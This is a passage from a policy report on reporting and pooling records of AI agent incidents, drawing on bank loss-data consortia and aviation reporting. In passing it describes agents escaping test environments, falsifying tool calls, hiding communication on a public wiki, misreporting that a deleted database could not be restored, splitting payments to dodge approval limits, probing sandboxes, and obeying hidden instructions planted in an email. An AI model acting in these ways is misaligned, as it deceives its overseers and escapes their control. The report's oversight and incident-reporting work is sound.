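- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited damage is far removed from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

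California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, as TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

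A trigger such as the deception condition can depend on evidence that emerges only after the reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before outside investigators reported in late August that agents had falsified some of their tool calls. That report strengthens the case for deception, but it came more than a month after OpenAI's staff noticed the activity, when California's 15 days would already have run out. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require a company to establish such facts before it reports, because reporting is meant to uncover them.

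In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt it did, because the attack caused none of the four harms in the EU AI Act. TNW points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable, although future ones may not be. Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The best argument for a duty is probably that OpenAI signed the code, which covers a model's whole life.

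OpenAI's other decisions show how much discretion the rules leave. It filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit that event under any of the four harms. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems. A count of formal reports would therefore reflect OpenAI's reading of the law more than its agents' behavior.

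A report may also contain too little. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. In October a Commission vice-president said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, says OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because the office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

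### Serious harm only, everything, or tiers

#### The case for a high threshold

Reports take time to write and to read. If a full report takes ten hours, the firm with 1,000 loss events a year would spend 10,000 hours on reports, about a year's work for six people. Reporting only the 50 largest would take 500 hours. Including near misses would add many more hours. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of automated alerts already create considerable work for the people who check them. A regulator that received every alert would have the same problem.

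A low threshold can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If each discovery creates a legal duty and perhaps bad publicity, a company that monitors carefully will look worse than one that checks nothing. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about duties that depend on a risk assessment, since a company could avoid those duties by doing a less thorough assessment.

These are good arguments against requiring long reports on every event, but they are weaker as a defence of the current state laws, which require little more than a date and a short summary. Reports that short could be required for many more events with only a modest added burden.

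#### The case for early warning

A regulator that hears only about serious harm learns about a weakness after it has hurt someone. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government and the public will often know by then anyway. In the invoice case, the most useful report might come from a firm that lost nothing because a clerk noticed the strange payee. If that report reached the other forty firms in time, they could check their own payment tools.

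Voluntary disclosure has been slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that a lower threshold would not be enough without a short deadline. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of internal package software. No outsider had yet been harmed, so only a rule that covered near misses would have required a report. A 15-day deadline would have let the report arrive as late as 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, while a 72-hour deadline would have required it by 8 July, the day the agents reached the public internet. Even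 then, someone would have had only hours to read the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

#### A tiered rule

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would reserve independent investigations for sufficiently serious cases. Arnold and Llerena would similarly use brief reports for a wide category of incidents and more demanding reports for narrower categories. If reporting quickly would interfere with stopping an incident, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. Companies could send less urgent information periodically, sometimes in anonymous or aggregated form.

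Part of this system exists already. Hennis finds that the EU's code mentions near misses in three places, although the AI Act never mentions them. Under the code, developers who signed it must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. They therefore need to track near misses, and passing on a short version would add little work. The code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason to stay silent, although courts and newspapers may not see it that way.

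For AI agents, a tiered rule could look like this:

| Tier | Events | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Serious or irreversible harm, or an agent that gets out of its permitted environment | A short notice within 72 hours, then a full account |
| Short entry | Smaller losses, and near misses that a person or luck prevented | A few standard fields, sent monthly |
| Count | Attacks and errors that a safeguard stopped as intended | One number for each type, sent quarterly |

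Short entries for events below the threshold could take fairly little time. If the firm with 1,000 loss events wrote full reports on 50 and spent five minutes on each of the other 950, it would need about 580 hours instead of 10,000. The short entries would also solve much of the statistical problem, because analysts would know that 950 events fell below the threshold and wouldn't have to guess the shape of the curve.

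The main weakness of tiers is that companies choose the tier for each event and have a reason to choose the lowest. A regulator could discourage this by asking for the full records of a small random sample of short entries. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommends infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file. It recommends that reporting cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of a model that anyone can download may never see what happens to it. A rule that applied only to developers would miss reports from people like the clerk who stopped the payment.

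### What could replace money as a measure of size

Financial loss is a fairly good measure of the invoice case but a poor one for many other agent incidents. A false police tip may cause no recorded financial loss, and a near miss by definition causes no loss. The state laws therefore rely partly on the size of the developer or the amount of computation used to train its model. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computation cannot account for agents, and that an agent's autonomy, setting and use of tools would be better criteria. Reversibility, scope of access and the number of people affected could measure the size of a particular incident.

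| Incident | Money lost | Could someone undo it? | What the agent could reach | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice case | €60,000 before recovery | Partly, since €25,000 came back | All the money in the account | One firm, or as many as forty-one |
| Replit's deleted database | Not known | Yes, although the agent said otherwise | A live database | A customer with records on more than 1,200 executives |
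| Visa applications on a government website | None known | Probably, since officials had processed none of them | A live application form | Mainly the agency's staff |
| Payment blocked by a limit | None | Nothing to undo | Payments up to the limit | Nobody |

**Reversibility** separates a nuisance from lasting damage. If an agent deletes a database that has a good backup, someone can restore it in an afternoon, but nobody can undo the publication of medical records. The AI Act already applies this test to disruptions of infrastructure. But reversibility may be unclear at first, as it was in the Replit case, and the firm in the invoice case could not know on the first day how much money it would recover. A rule should therefore treat an event as irreversible until someone has restored what was lost.

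**Scope of access** is the only one of the three measures that shows how much harm a near miss could have done. If an agent with an unlimited payment tool obeys a hostile email but a typing error makes the payment fail, the firm loses nothing, but it could have lost everything in the account. A firm can also check an agent's permissions immediately, without waiting to see what the damage costs. On its own, however, this measure would include far too much. Matias and Zhang report that half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

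**The number of people affected** is easy to understand and could capture harms that are small for each person but widespread. However, it depends heavily on how people count. In the invoice case, a firm that knows only about its own loss would report one victim. The number also doesn't reflect how badly each person was harmed, so ten people who receive a misleading email count the same as ten who lose their savings.

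Combining these measures into a single score would require weights that nobody has a good basis for choosing. A simpler rule would require a full report if an event meets any one of several conditions, for example if nobody can undo the harm, if it affects more than 500 people, or if an agent acts outside its permissions on a live system. The figure of 500 is arbitrary, as €20,000 is for banks, so regulators should expect to change it, and companies should report how many people were affected as well as whether the event met the condition.

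## Sharing incident records among competitors

Firms that could learn from an incident may never see the report sent to a regulator. GovAI points out that the EU's rules, for example, do not require AI developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with one another. In the invoice case, the forty other firms that received the same email would want to know about the theft, but the firm that lost the money has little reason to tell them, because some may be its competitors and the story makes it look careless. Banks were just as reluctant when they began to pool records of their losses, so they wrote rules that let each bank see the others' mistakes without knowing who had made them.

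### How ORX works

More than a dozen large banks planned ORX in talks that began in mid-2001. They chose Switzerland for its privacy and confidentiality laws, according to *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, and intended ORX to replace earlier pools in Europe and North America. Ten institutions founded it in 2002, according to a Risk.net profile titled *ORX*. The members own it, and under ORX's *Articles of Association* (2020), each has one vote at the general meeting and any profit must stay in the association.

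When ORX had 15 members, its chairman said it needed between 20 and 30 (*ORX seeks to double membership*). It had 36 by the time of its first report, which covered its first five years and counted 63,554 events with losses of €21.8 billion (*ORX report rounds up loss events for members*). ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on data from 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, with gross losses of €674 billion. More than 140 financial firms now belong to the ORX network.

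If a member bank suffered the invoice theft, its record would go through four steps:

1. The bank removes customer data and other confidential details, then classifies the loss under ORX's reporting standard.
2. It uploads the record in the next quarterly submission. Under the 2011 rules, members sent their whole loss history each time, which let them correct old entries.
3. ORX checks the data for quality before releasing anything.
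4. Other contributing banks can read the record. They see neither the bank's name nor its country, only a region.

According to Laycock, ORX handled queries to its members through the accounting firm PwC in 2011. ORX sent PwC the results of its tests, and PwC asked the bank concerned for an explanation and passed the answer back. Members can use the released data to compare themselves with their peers, or read it event by event, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*.

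The process is slow. In 2012, members submitted their first-quarter losses between 21 May and 1 June. A bank that lost money on 10 January could have waited more than four months to report it, and the other members would have waited longer while ORX checked the data. This is fast enough for studying losses but too slow to warn anyone about an email already in their inbox.

### What the rules are for

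#### Free riding

*On the optimal design of operational risk data consortia* (Kiss and Homolya, 2013) models data sharing among identical banks as a game. Honest reports from the others help a bank manage its risks, but reporting its own large loss can hurt it, mainly because the news might leak. Each bank would therefore prefer to see the others' losses and hide its own. If the banks exchange data only once and nobody can check it, each does better by misreporting, and the pool becomes worthless. If they expect to keep exchanging data indefinitely, honest reporting becomes possible because a bank that misreports may lose good data in future, though general misreporting also remains possible.

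ORX members can see reports only from the databases they contribute to. This excludes a bank that submits nothing, but not one that submits its routine losses and omits the embarrassing ones. Kiss and Homolya therefore added to their model a supervisor who sometimes checks a bank's reports and punishes it for cheating. They found that a large enough fine prevents cheating, but that excluding cheats from the pool does not always do so, even if the exclusion is permanent.

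As an illustration with invented figures, suppose hiding a loss saves a bank €2,000 in effort and worry, and the supervisor has a 5% chance of catching it. Exclusion can cost the bank no more than its membership is worth. If that is €30,000, the expected punishment is €1,500, so the bank gains by hiding the loss. A fine has no such limit, and one above €40,000 would make honesty the better choice.

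Kiss and Homolya knew of no consortium that fined its members, and they warned that putting a price on honesty could make members less willing to cooperate. ORX's 2020 articles allow both fines and exclusion. A bank that ORX excludes loses the right to use the data it already has, while one that resigns can keep using it, permanently if it was a member for more than five years.

#### Uneven quality

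An honest bank can still submit poor records. ORX addresses this with a common standard, which it publishes for free so that other firms can use it too. Agreeing on definitions was slow, and *ORR Innovation Awards* reports that ORX spent three years developing a replacement for its original 2004 standard. Under the 2011 edition, ORX assessed each submission on its punctuality, format, completeness and compliance with the standard, and on how quickly the bank answered questions. Each member also had to review its data every year with someone independent, such as a colleague from another department.

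#### Identification

Other details in a record can identify a bank even after its name is removed, so ORX groups countries into regions and controls when old records appear. If thousands of past losses appeared in the database just after one new member joined, the other members would know whose they were. Under the 2011 rules, ORX added histories from new members or newly acquired businesses only in special rounds involving at least four banks. When a bank leaves, its records stay, partly because deleting them would reveal which ones it had submitted.

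#### Legal exposure

ORX members remove customer data before submitting anything, and the 2011 standard let them withhold some events because of legal concerns. For losses of at least €10 million, they also gave one to three "alleged causes", a term that did not amount to an admission of fault. ORX's confidentiality rules do not apply when a law, a public authority or a member's regulator requires disclosure. The members and ORX must then work together to keep the disclosure as narrow as the law allows.

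#### Competition law

Competition authorities worry that rivals who exchange information may use it to coordinate prices or plans. ORX's records describe past losses, and a separate body collects them and removes the names. These features probably reduce the legal risk, although the banks may have adopted them mainly for confidentiality. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly recommends that reinsurers, industry bodies or regulators organize shared projects, instead of competing insurers arranging them directly with each other.

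### Two other pools, and a scheme for individuals

Italian banks pool their losses through DIPO, which the Italian Banking Association runs. It had 34 member banks when Finextra's *Italian interbank consortium to share operational risk data* described its new platform. DIPO hides each bank's identity from other banks and outsiders, but its staff know who submitted each event. Kiss and Homolya explain that this lets the staff compare reports with other databases and press banks to report properly. The Bank of Italy also sometimes requests data, which gives members another reason to be accurate. DIPO gets better records by giving up some anonymity, which works only if the banks trust its staff.

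ORIC, a consortium for insurers and asset managers, began in 2005. Its members share near misses as well as losses, according to Coombe's *It's all about data*, which also stresses the value of written descriptions in helping firms learn from an event. But Kiss and Homolya note that a good description may also reveal who wrote it. By 2016, ORIC had 40 members and held more than 8,500 anonymised events from them and over 19,000 from public sources, according to *Best operational risk initiative* (2016). Since the public events outnumbered the members' own, the members' reports must have been valuable more for their detail than their number.

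All these pools depend on employees telling their own firms about mistakes. Coombe describes firms where fear of blame discourages reporting and near misses go unreported. A consortium never receives records of those events, however good its rules are.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids this problem by taking reports directly from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. NASA has no power to punish anyone. Its staff read each report, remove identifying details, and return the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

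The FAA also waives the penalty if it learns of a violation in some other way, provided that the person reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no recent violations. But the FAA can still record the violation, and other people can still sue.

An AI version of the aviation reporting system could collect reports from people whom a company consortium would miss. The operator in the invoice case might be more willing to tell a neutral body about the active login than to tell a manager. But the FAA can offer pilots valuable protection because it has the power to suspend their licences. No agency licenses the operators of AI agents, and operators probably fear their employers most. To offer similar protection, a government would have to restrict what employers can do to people who report their own honest mistakes.

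### What exists for AI in late 2026

AI companies can report incidents to several places, but none works much like ORX. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes developers' and deployers' records as detailed but isolated from one another, while academic and non-profit collections cover more companies in less detail.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, opened a site for confidential reports in April 2025. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the site accepts reports of model tampering, adversarial data injections, voice cloning and other malicious acts. The invoice theft would fit, but the version in which the agent misreads an account number probably would not.

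The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is among developers, so the firm in the invoice case and its forty counterparts would not automatically receive this information.

The US government's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI. Companies in some industries already use such centres to warn one another about security threats. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reported in July 2026 that the plans "appear to have stalled". The law that supports this kind of sharing has also lapsed repeatedly, leaving companies less certain of their legal position. The proposed centre was meant for critical infrastructure, so most users of AI agents would have gained little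 from it.

#### The White House process

In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance and set up channels for receiving reports of incidents and near misses. Fischer and Presta write that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

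The guidance concentrates on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's safeguards. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes events caused primarily by prompt injection, so it would exclude the invoice theft, though it might include an agent that split a payment to avoid an approval limit. The task force's process is broader and may cover both.

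These channels send information to the government, so they would work as a pool only if the government sent lessons back. Reporting is also risky for a company because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Even if agencies agree, private plaintiffs could still sue. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which shield companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly.

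#### The insurers' plan

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents from their customers' claims and public sources. The database would be modeled on CyberAcuView, which major insurers created in 2021 to pool data on cyberattacks after years of keeping their figures to themselves. In the United States, an exemption in insurance law lets insurers pool claims without violating competition law, but AI developers could not rely on it. The paper identifies rivalry between insurers as the main obstacle, but argues that hoarding AI data makes little sense because the data go out of date within months.

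The plan also argues that much AI incident data is less sensitive than data on cyberattacks. For example, knowing how often a model invents facts doesn't help an attacker or identify anyone. This is a good argument for sharing data on errors but a weaker one for sharing details of the invoice theft, because the hidden text in the email could help another thief.

Insurance claims would solve part of the free-rider problem, since a firm that hides a loss from its insurer does not get paid. They would still leave out near misses, uninsured losses and losses too small to claim. Insurers may also not know which claims to include. The plan finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary policies that never mention AI, so a claims handler could record the invoice case as fraud without asking what software paid the thief.

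### Why removing names would not hide a leading developer

Only five or six companies build the most capable models. If one of six submits an anonymous report, each of the others has only five suspects, compared with 78 in a pool of 79 banks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so an incident involving a widely used model leaves even fewer suspects. Details in the report would often identify the company. For example, few companies could have submitted a report about an unreleased model that broke out of a cybersecurity test.

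Publishing only totals can still reveal individual companies' records. Suppose the six companies learn that the group had three break-outs last quarter. A company that had two of them knows that the other five had one between them. If a journalist then links that break-out to one of the five, the company can infer that the remaining four had none.

The pool could withhold any figure that came from fewer than four companies, much as ORX requires four banks before it adds new histories. But then it would publish very little. If each of six developers independently has a 20% chance of a certain kind of incident in a quarter, at least four will have one in only about 2% of quarters. In a pool of 80 firms with the same 20% chance, at least four would have one almost every quarter.

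Small pools can still succeed. Kiss and Homolya mention a German consortium with eleven banks, the smallest they knew of. ORX's pool for insurers had six firms signed up and four more in talks when *ORX launches insurance loss data sharing service* described the plan. It now has more than 20, according to ORX's *Global Insurance Loss Data Service*. But mistyped payments look much the same from one insurer to another, while an AI developer's worst incidents may be unlike anything its rivals have experienced, which would make them more informative and easier to identify.

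The leading developers would probably do better to share incident reports under their own names. A contract could limit who reads the reports and forbid using them in marketing. ORX's articles contain similar limits. Members may use the data only internally, and only staff who need the reports should see them. Named sharing lets engineers ask follow-up questions, which matters when an incident is new to everyone.

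Developers may hold back anything that would embarrass them in front of competitors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* questions whether any voluntary scheme will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation. Reports that name the developer of an unreleased model could also reveal its commercial plans, and sharing those with competitors might draw scrutiny from competition authorities. A government body could receive the sensitive parts and pass on only the lessons, but it would need staff who understand the material, and companies would need to trust it.

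### A pool of deployers

Firms that use AI agents resemble banks more closely than AI developers do. There are many such firms, and large numbers of them give agents similar jobs, such as paying invoices or answering customers. Like a bank, each firm has too few serious failures to learn much from its own records.

A deployers' pool could also name the model without naming the firm. Suppose 80 firms pool records from their accounts agents and one reports the invoice theft. The record can give the model, its version, the unlimited payment tool and the active login, and readers would still have to guess which firm reported it. Developers would dislike seeing their models listed, and a popular model would appear often because many firms use it. But a firm needs this information to choose a model or set its permissions, and a pool of developers could hardly provide it without revealing which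 developer reported the incident.

Several parts of the bank model would be harder to copy:

- **The incentive to join.** Banks needed outside losses for their capital calculations. An ordinary firm has no such rule, so an insurer or a large customer may have to ask it to join.
- **The quality of the records.** Banks have departments that track losses. A small firm may know that money disappeared but not which version of the model its supplier was running.
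- **The range of businesses.** A hospital and an online shop may have little to learn from each other's agents. Separate pools for particular tasks would make the records more relevant but leave fewer firms in each, which weakens anonymity.

Banks could start soonest because they already report their losses to ORX. If ORX added an AI flag to its standard, members could compare AI-related losses without a new organisation or contract. This would cover only financial firms and mostly leave out near misses. Other industries would need someone to run a pool, and trade associations and insurers seem the most likely candidates. An association that collects records from its own members could follow ORX, which lets industry associations join and submit data for their member firms.

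ORX's quarterly schedule would also need to change, because the forty other firms would learn about the email long after they had opened it. A separate warning could go out the same day, with the hidden text and the false payee's details but not the amount of money. Few firms would mind sharing that much, because receiving a hostile email isn't embarrassing.

### Confidential pools and public records

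The main argument for confidentiality is that firms will report more, and more honestly, if outsiders cannot see the reports. Firms have reason to fear publicity. Perry and de Fontnouvelle (2005, cited in Kiss and Homolya) found that a bank's market value fell by about as much as the loss itself when the loss had an outside cause, and by more when the cause was internal fraud. A confidential pool can therefore include small losses, near misses and unflattering details that no company would publish. Its members can also discuss a weakness before criminals know about it.

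But confidentiality does not guarantee honest reporting. Kiss and Homolya mention Argentina, where banks had to join a loss database and might conceal information if they feared a leak. Complete anonymity can make reports less reliable, because nobody can check a report without knowing who sent it.

Public records serve people whom a pool of companies would exclude. Hugging Face did not belong to any group that would have warned it about OpenAI's agents. Customers, researchers and legislators also need to know what goes wrong. Outsiders can correct a public account, as Epoch AI could when Trajectory Labs published its version of events. A closed group may prefer not to disclose its members' failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

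According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), OpenAI announced a framework in September for publicly reporting cases in which its models misbehave, and disclosed six more cases. This weakens the claim that companies will discuss incidents only in private. However, OpenAI chose which cases to include, and a smaller company with less public attention might see no benefit in doing the same.

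When an AI agent causes serious harm, the public's interest in knowing what happened seems to outweigh the company's interest in secrecy, so the company should be named in a public account, even if some technical details stay private. Small losses and near misses are much more common, and a confidential pool would probably collect better evidence about them, because few firms would publish them voluntarily and readers rarely need to know which firm was involved.

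Several existing schemes combine open and confidential sharing. ORX keeps its full report for members and paying customers but publishes a summary. ORIC puts public events and its members' own events in the same system. NASA keeps its reporters' identities secret but publishes many of their reports, so an airline that never filed one can still learn from them. DIPO keeps records from the public, but the central bank can sometimes see them.

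The two-level record proposed earlier for the invoice case, with one parent event and a linked occurrence for each firm, would suit this kind of arrangement:

| Part of the record | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with the hidden text and the false payee | Pool members, the model's developer and the payee's bank | The same day |
| One firm's losses, permissions and supervision | Pool members, without the firm's name | The next quarterly release |
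| Parent event: how the attack worked, which model was involved, how many firms reported it and what stopped it | Everyone | After the developer has had time to fix the weakness |

The developer would often want more time before the last part became public. A fixed limit would prevent endless delay, just as security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days before publishing a flaw. The pool's managers could extend the limit if publication would clearly help thieves, but they should not leave the decision to the developer. They would also need to check the parent event before publishing it. If only two firms had reported the email and one had already spoken to a newspaper, the other firm's rivals could learn more from even a bare count than that firm had agreed to share.

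## Estimating rates and losses from combined records

Suppose 80 firms in a deployers' pool want to know how often an accounts agent pays the wrong person and how much each mistake costs. Few of them have seen enough mistakes to answer from their own records, so the pool's analysts combine the firms' records with those in the public collections. If the analysts simply add up the entries, the result will depend heavily on who reported what. They need to allow for this, and also for how much work the agents did, how large the firms are, how many firms use the same model, and how old the records are.

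### How events come to light

Kumar and colleagues looked separately at the 336 records in the Agent Incident Registry in which a generative AI system itself took the action. In 81 of these (24%), a real party suffered harm. It is tempting to read this as a 24% chance that an agent failure does damage, but the share depends mostly on how events became public. The pattern is clearest in the full registry of 487 records:

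| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| The agent failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers staged a demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers disclosed another 100 weaknesses that had caused no harm next year and nothing else changed, the share of entries in the full registry that involved actual harm would fall from 38% to 31%, even though agents would be no safer.

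The share of records involving harm also depends on how much a few prolific sources publish. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm, and leaving them out raises the share from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40% (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues do not regard any of these figures as a corrected estimate.

The same problem can make comparisons between kinds of agent misleading. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, which have the least autonomy, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining events, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents, so most of the gap disappears. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted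 the figures for the full registry to give every level of autonomy the same mix of routes to publication, the share of records involving harm ranged only from 34% to 45% across levels. Autonomy may still affect how often harm occurs, but these records aren't enough to establish that, partly because some of the groups contain only one or two events.

#### Incidents that the collections miss

Adding a second database captures some incidents missing from the first. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents in AIAAIC with 16 in the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. The two lists together contain 30 different incidents.

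Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have not caught. The AI Incident Database has six of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of about 53, of which both databases missed about 23. This calculation assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both rely on public reports, and a famous incident will probably reach both, so the true total is likely to be higher than 53. Kumar and colleagues reject this use of duplicates for their own registry, because its sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random. The estimate would be rough even without these problems, because the two databases share only six incidents.

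Overlap also causes double counting. Wang and colleagues searched the same two databases more widely and found just 29 duplicates among 979 records by comparing titles and descriptions. The databases may overlap even less outside the small sample, but the comparison may also have missed some duplicates.

Some kinds of incident can be missing from every database. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched financial regulators' websites for trading errors since 2010 that they could attribute to AI-driven systems. They found 20, none of which appeared in any of four AI incident databases, including AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They note that financial firms report such errors confidentially to regulators, who may withhold the details to avoid unsettling markets, but this can't fully explain why these 20 were missing, because the regulators had published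 them. The databases depend on news stories and volunteers, who may not read regulators' notices, and some editors may not think of an older trading program as AI.

Gupta and colleagues then generated 2,999 artificial records modelled on the 20 real ones to test their design for a new database. Such records can help test software, but they add no evidence about how often trading systems fail.

#### Correcting for publicity

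Banks have the same problem with public loss data, because newspapers are more likely to report a large loss than a small one. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) estimates this difference from two commercial databases of losses above $1 million. There is no fixed size above which losses become public, so its model lets the chance of a report rise gradually with the size of the loss.

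Their model has two parts. Let *x* be the logarithm of a loss minus the logarithm of $1 million. The density of all losses, reported or not, is

f(*x*) = e^(−*x*/*b*) / *b*

and the chance that a loss of that size becomes public is

G(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − τ)))

Here *b* describes how common very large losses are, τ is the size at which a loss has an even chance of becoming public, and β describes how quickly that chance rises with size. The reported losses follow f(*x*)G(*x*), rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues chose the values of *b*, β and τ that best fitted the reported losses.

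They estimated that a $5 million loss had a 10% chance of appearing in a database, an $86 million loss 50%, and a $500 million loss 80%. Each reported loss of $5 million therefore represents about ten that occurred, while each one of $500 million represents 1.25. In the raw data, one loss in a hundred exceeded $300 million. Correcting for this underreporting lowered that threshold to a little over $20 million.

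This correction, like the one for a threshold, depends on the assumed shape of the curve. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues also found that reported losses differed between lines of business, but they couldn't tell whether the losses themselves differed or only the chance that a loss became public. Any comparison of AI developers would have the same problem, because a developer with many public incidents may have worse agents or may just attract more reporters and security researchers.

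The method would be hard to apply to AI agents because most public records give no amount of money, and publicity depends on much more than size. With a confidential pool, analysts could measure the chance of publicity directly. If the pool's members had recorded 200 incidents and the public collections contained 10 of them, the chance would be about 5%. The analysts could repeat the comparison for thefts, mistaken payments and near misses. This would not require a guess about the shape of a curve, but it would work only for the kinds of firm in the pool, and members may hide some incidents from the pool too.

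### Turning a count into a rate

Suppose one agent has 12 incidents in 40 million tasks and another has 3 in 1 million. The second has a quarter as many incidents but fails ten times as often per task. The epidemiologists Jiang and Colditz (2026) argue in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* that without a defined population at risk, incident reports provide neither rates nor valid comparisons. NASA similarly warns that its voluntary aviation reports can't be used to show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

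Driverless cars are easier to study because companies can count the miles they drive. Researchers can compare crashes per million miles with the figure for human drivers, although they still have to allow for the difference between an empty freeway and a city centre. Agents have no equally obvious unit, and each candidate can mislead:

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as one invoice | Close to what the firm wants done | Tasks differ in length and difficulty |
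| Action, such as one tool call | Easy to count from logs | An agent that takes more steps to do the same job looks safer |
| Hour of running time | Easy to measure | A faster agent does more work in an hour, so it may look riskier |
| Euro paid out | Suits thefts and payment errors | Does not suit most other harms |

Measuring errors per action instead of per invoice can change how agents rank. If two agents each misdirect one payment per 100,000 invoices, but the first takes 10 actions per invoice and the second takes 40, the second looks four times safer per action, but this gives a firm that needs its invoices paid no reason to prefer it.

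Jiang and Colditz measured in tasks rather than clock time because models work at different speeds. In one of their studies, 200 agents built on nine models each completed the same 18 tasks. The researchers recorded "probing", which included looking outside the assigned folder or trying something that the environment blocked. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks, but 36% of agents did it at least once. A pooled estimate that confused the two figures would be off by a factor of two.

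Their results also suggest recording how long an agent has been working. Agents opened unnecessary files in 32% of their first six tasks and 19% of the remaining twelve, while the rate of probing stayed about the same. A firm that restarts its agent for every invoice might therefore see some behaviours at a different rate than a firm that keeps the same agent running all day. These were standard tasks in an artificial environment, so the percentages may not apply to deployed agents.

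#### Counting the opportunities for harm

Even a count of tasks can hide differences in exposure, because an agent can obey a hostile email only if it reads one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 33,814 test runs in which researchers planted hostile instructions in the agents' surroundings. The agents read the instructions in 53.4% of the runs. The failure being tested for occurred in 20.4% of those runs, and in 0.2% of the runs in which the agent never reached the instructions.

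This matters when comparing models. GPT-5.6 Terra failed in 19% of all runs and Qwen3 235B in 13%, because Terra read the planted instructions more often, in 63% of its runs compared with 40% for Qwen. Among the runs in which they read the instructions, the failure rates were almost the same, at 30% for Terra and 31% for Qwen. A firm choosing a model would still care about the overall rate, while a developer trying to make a model ignore hostile text would learn more from the rate among runs in which the model read it.

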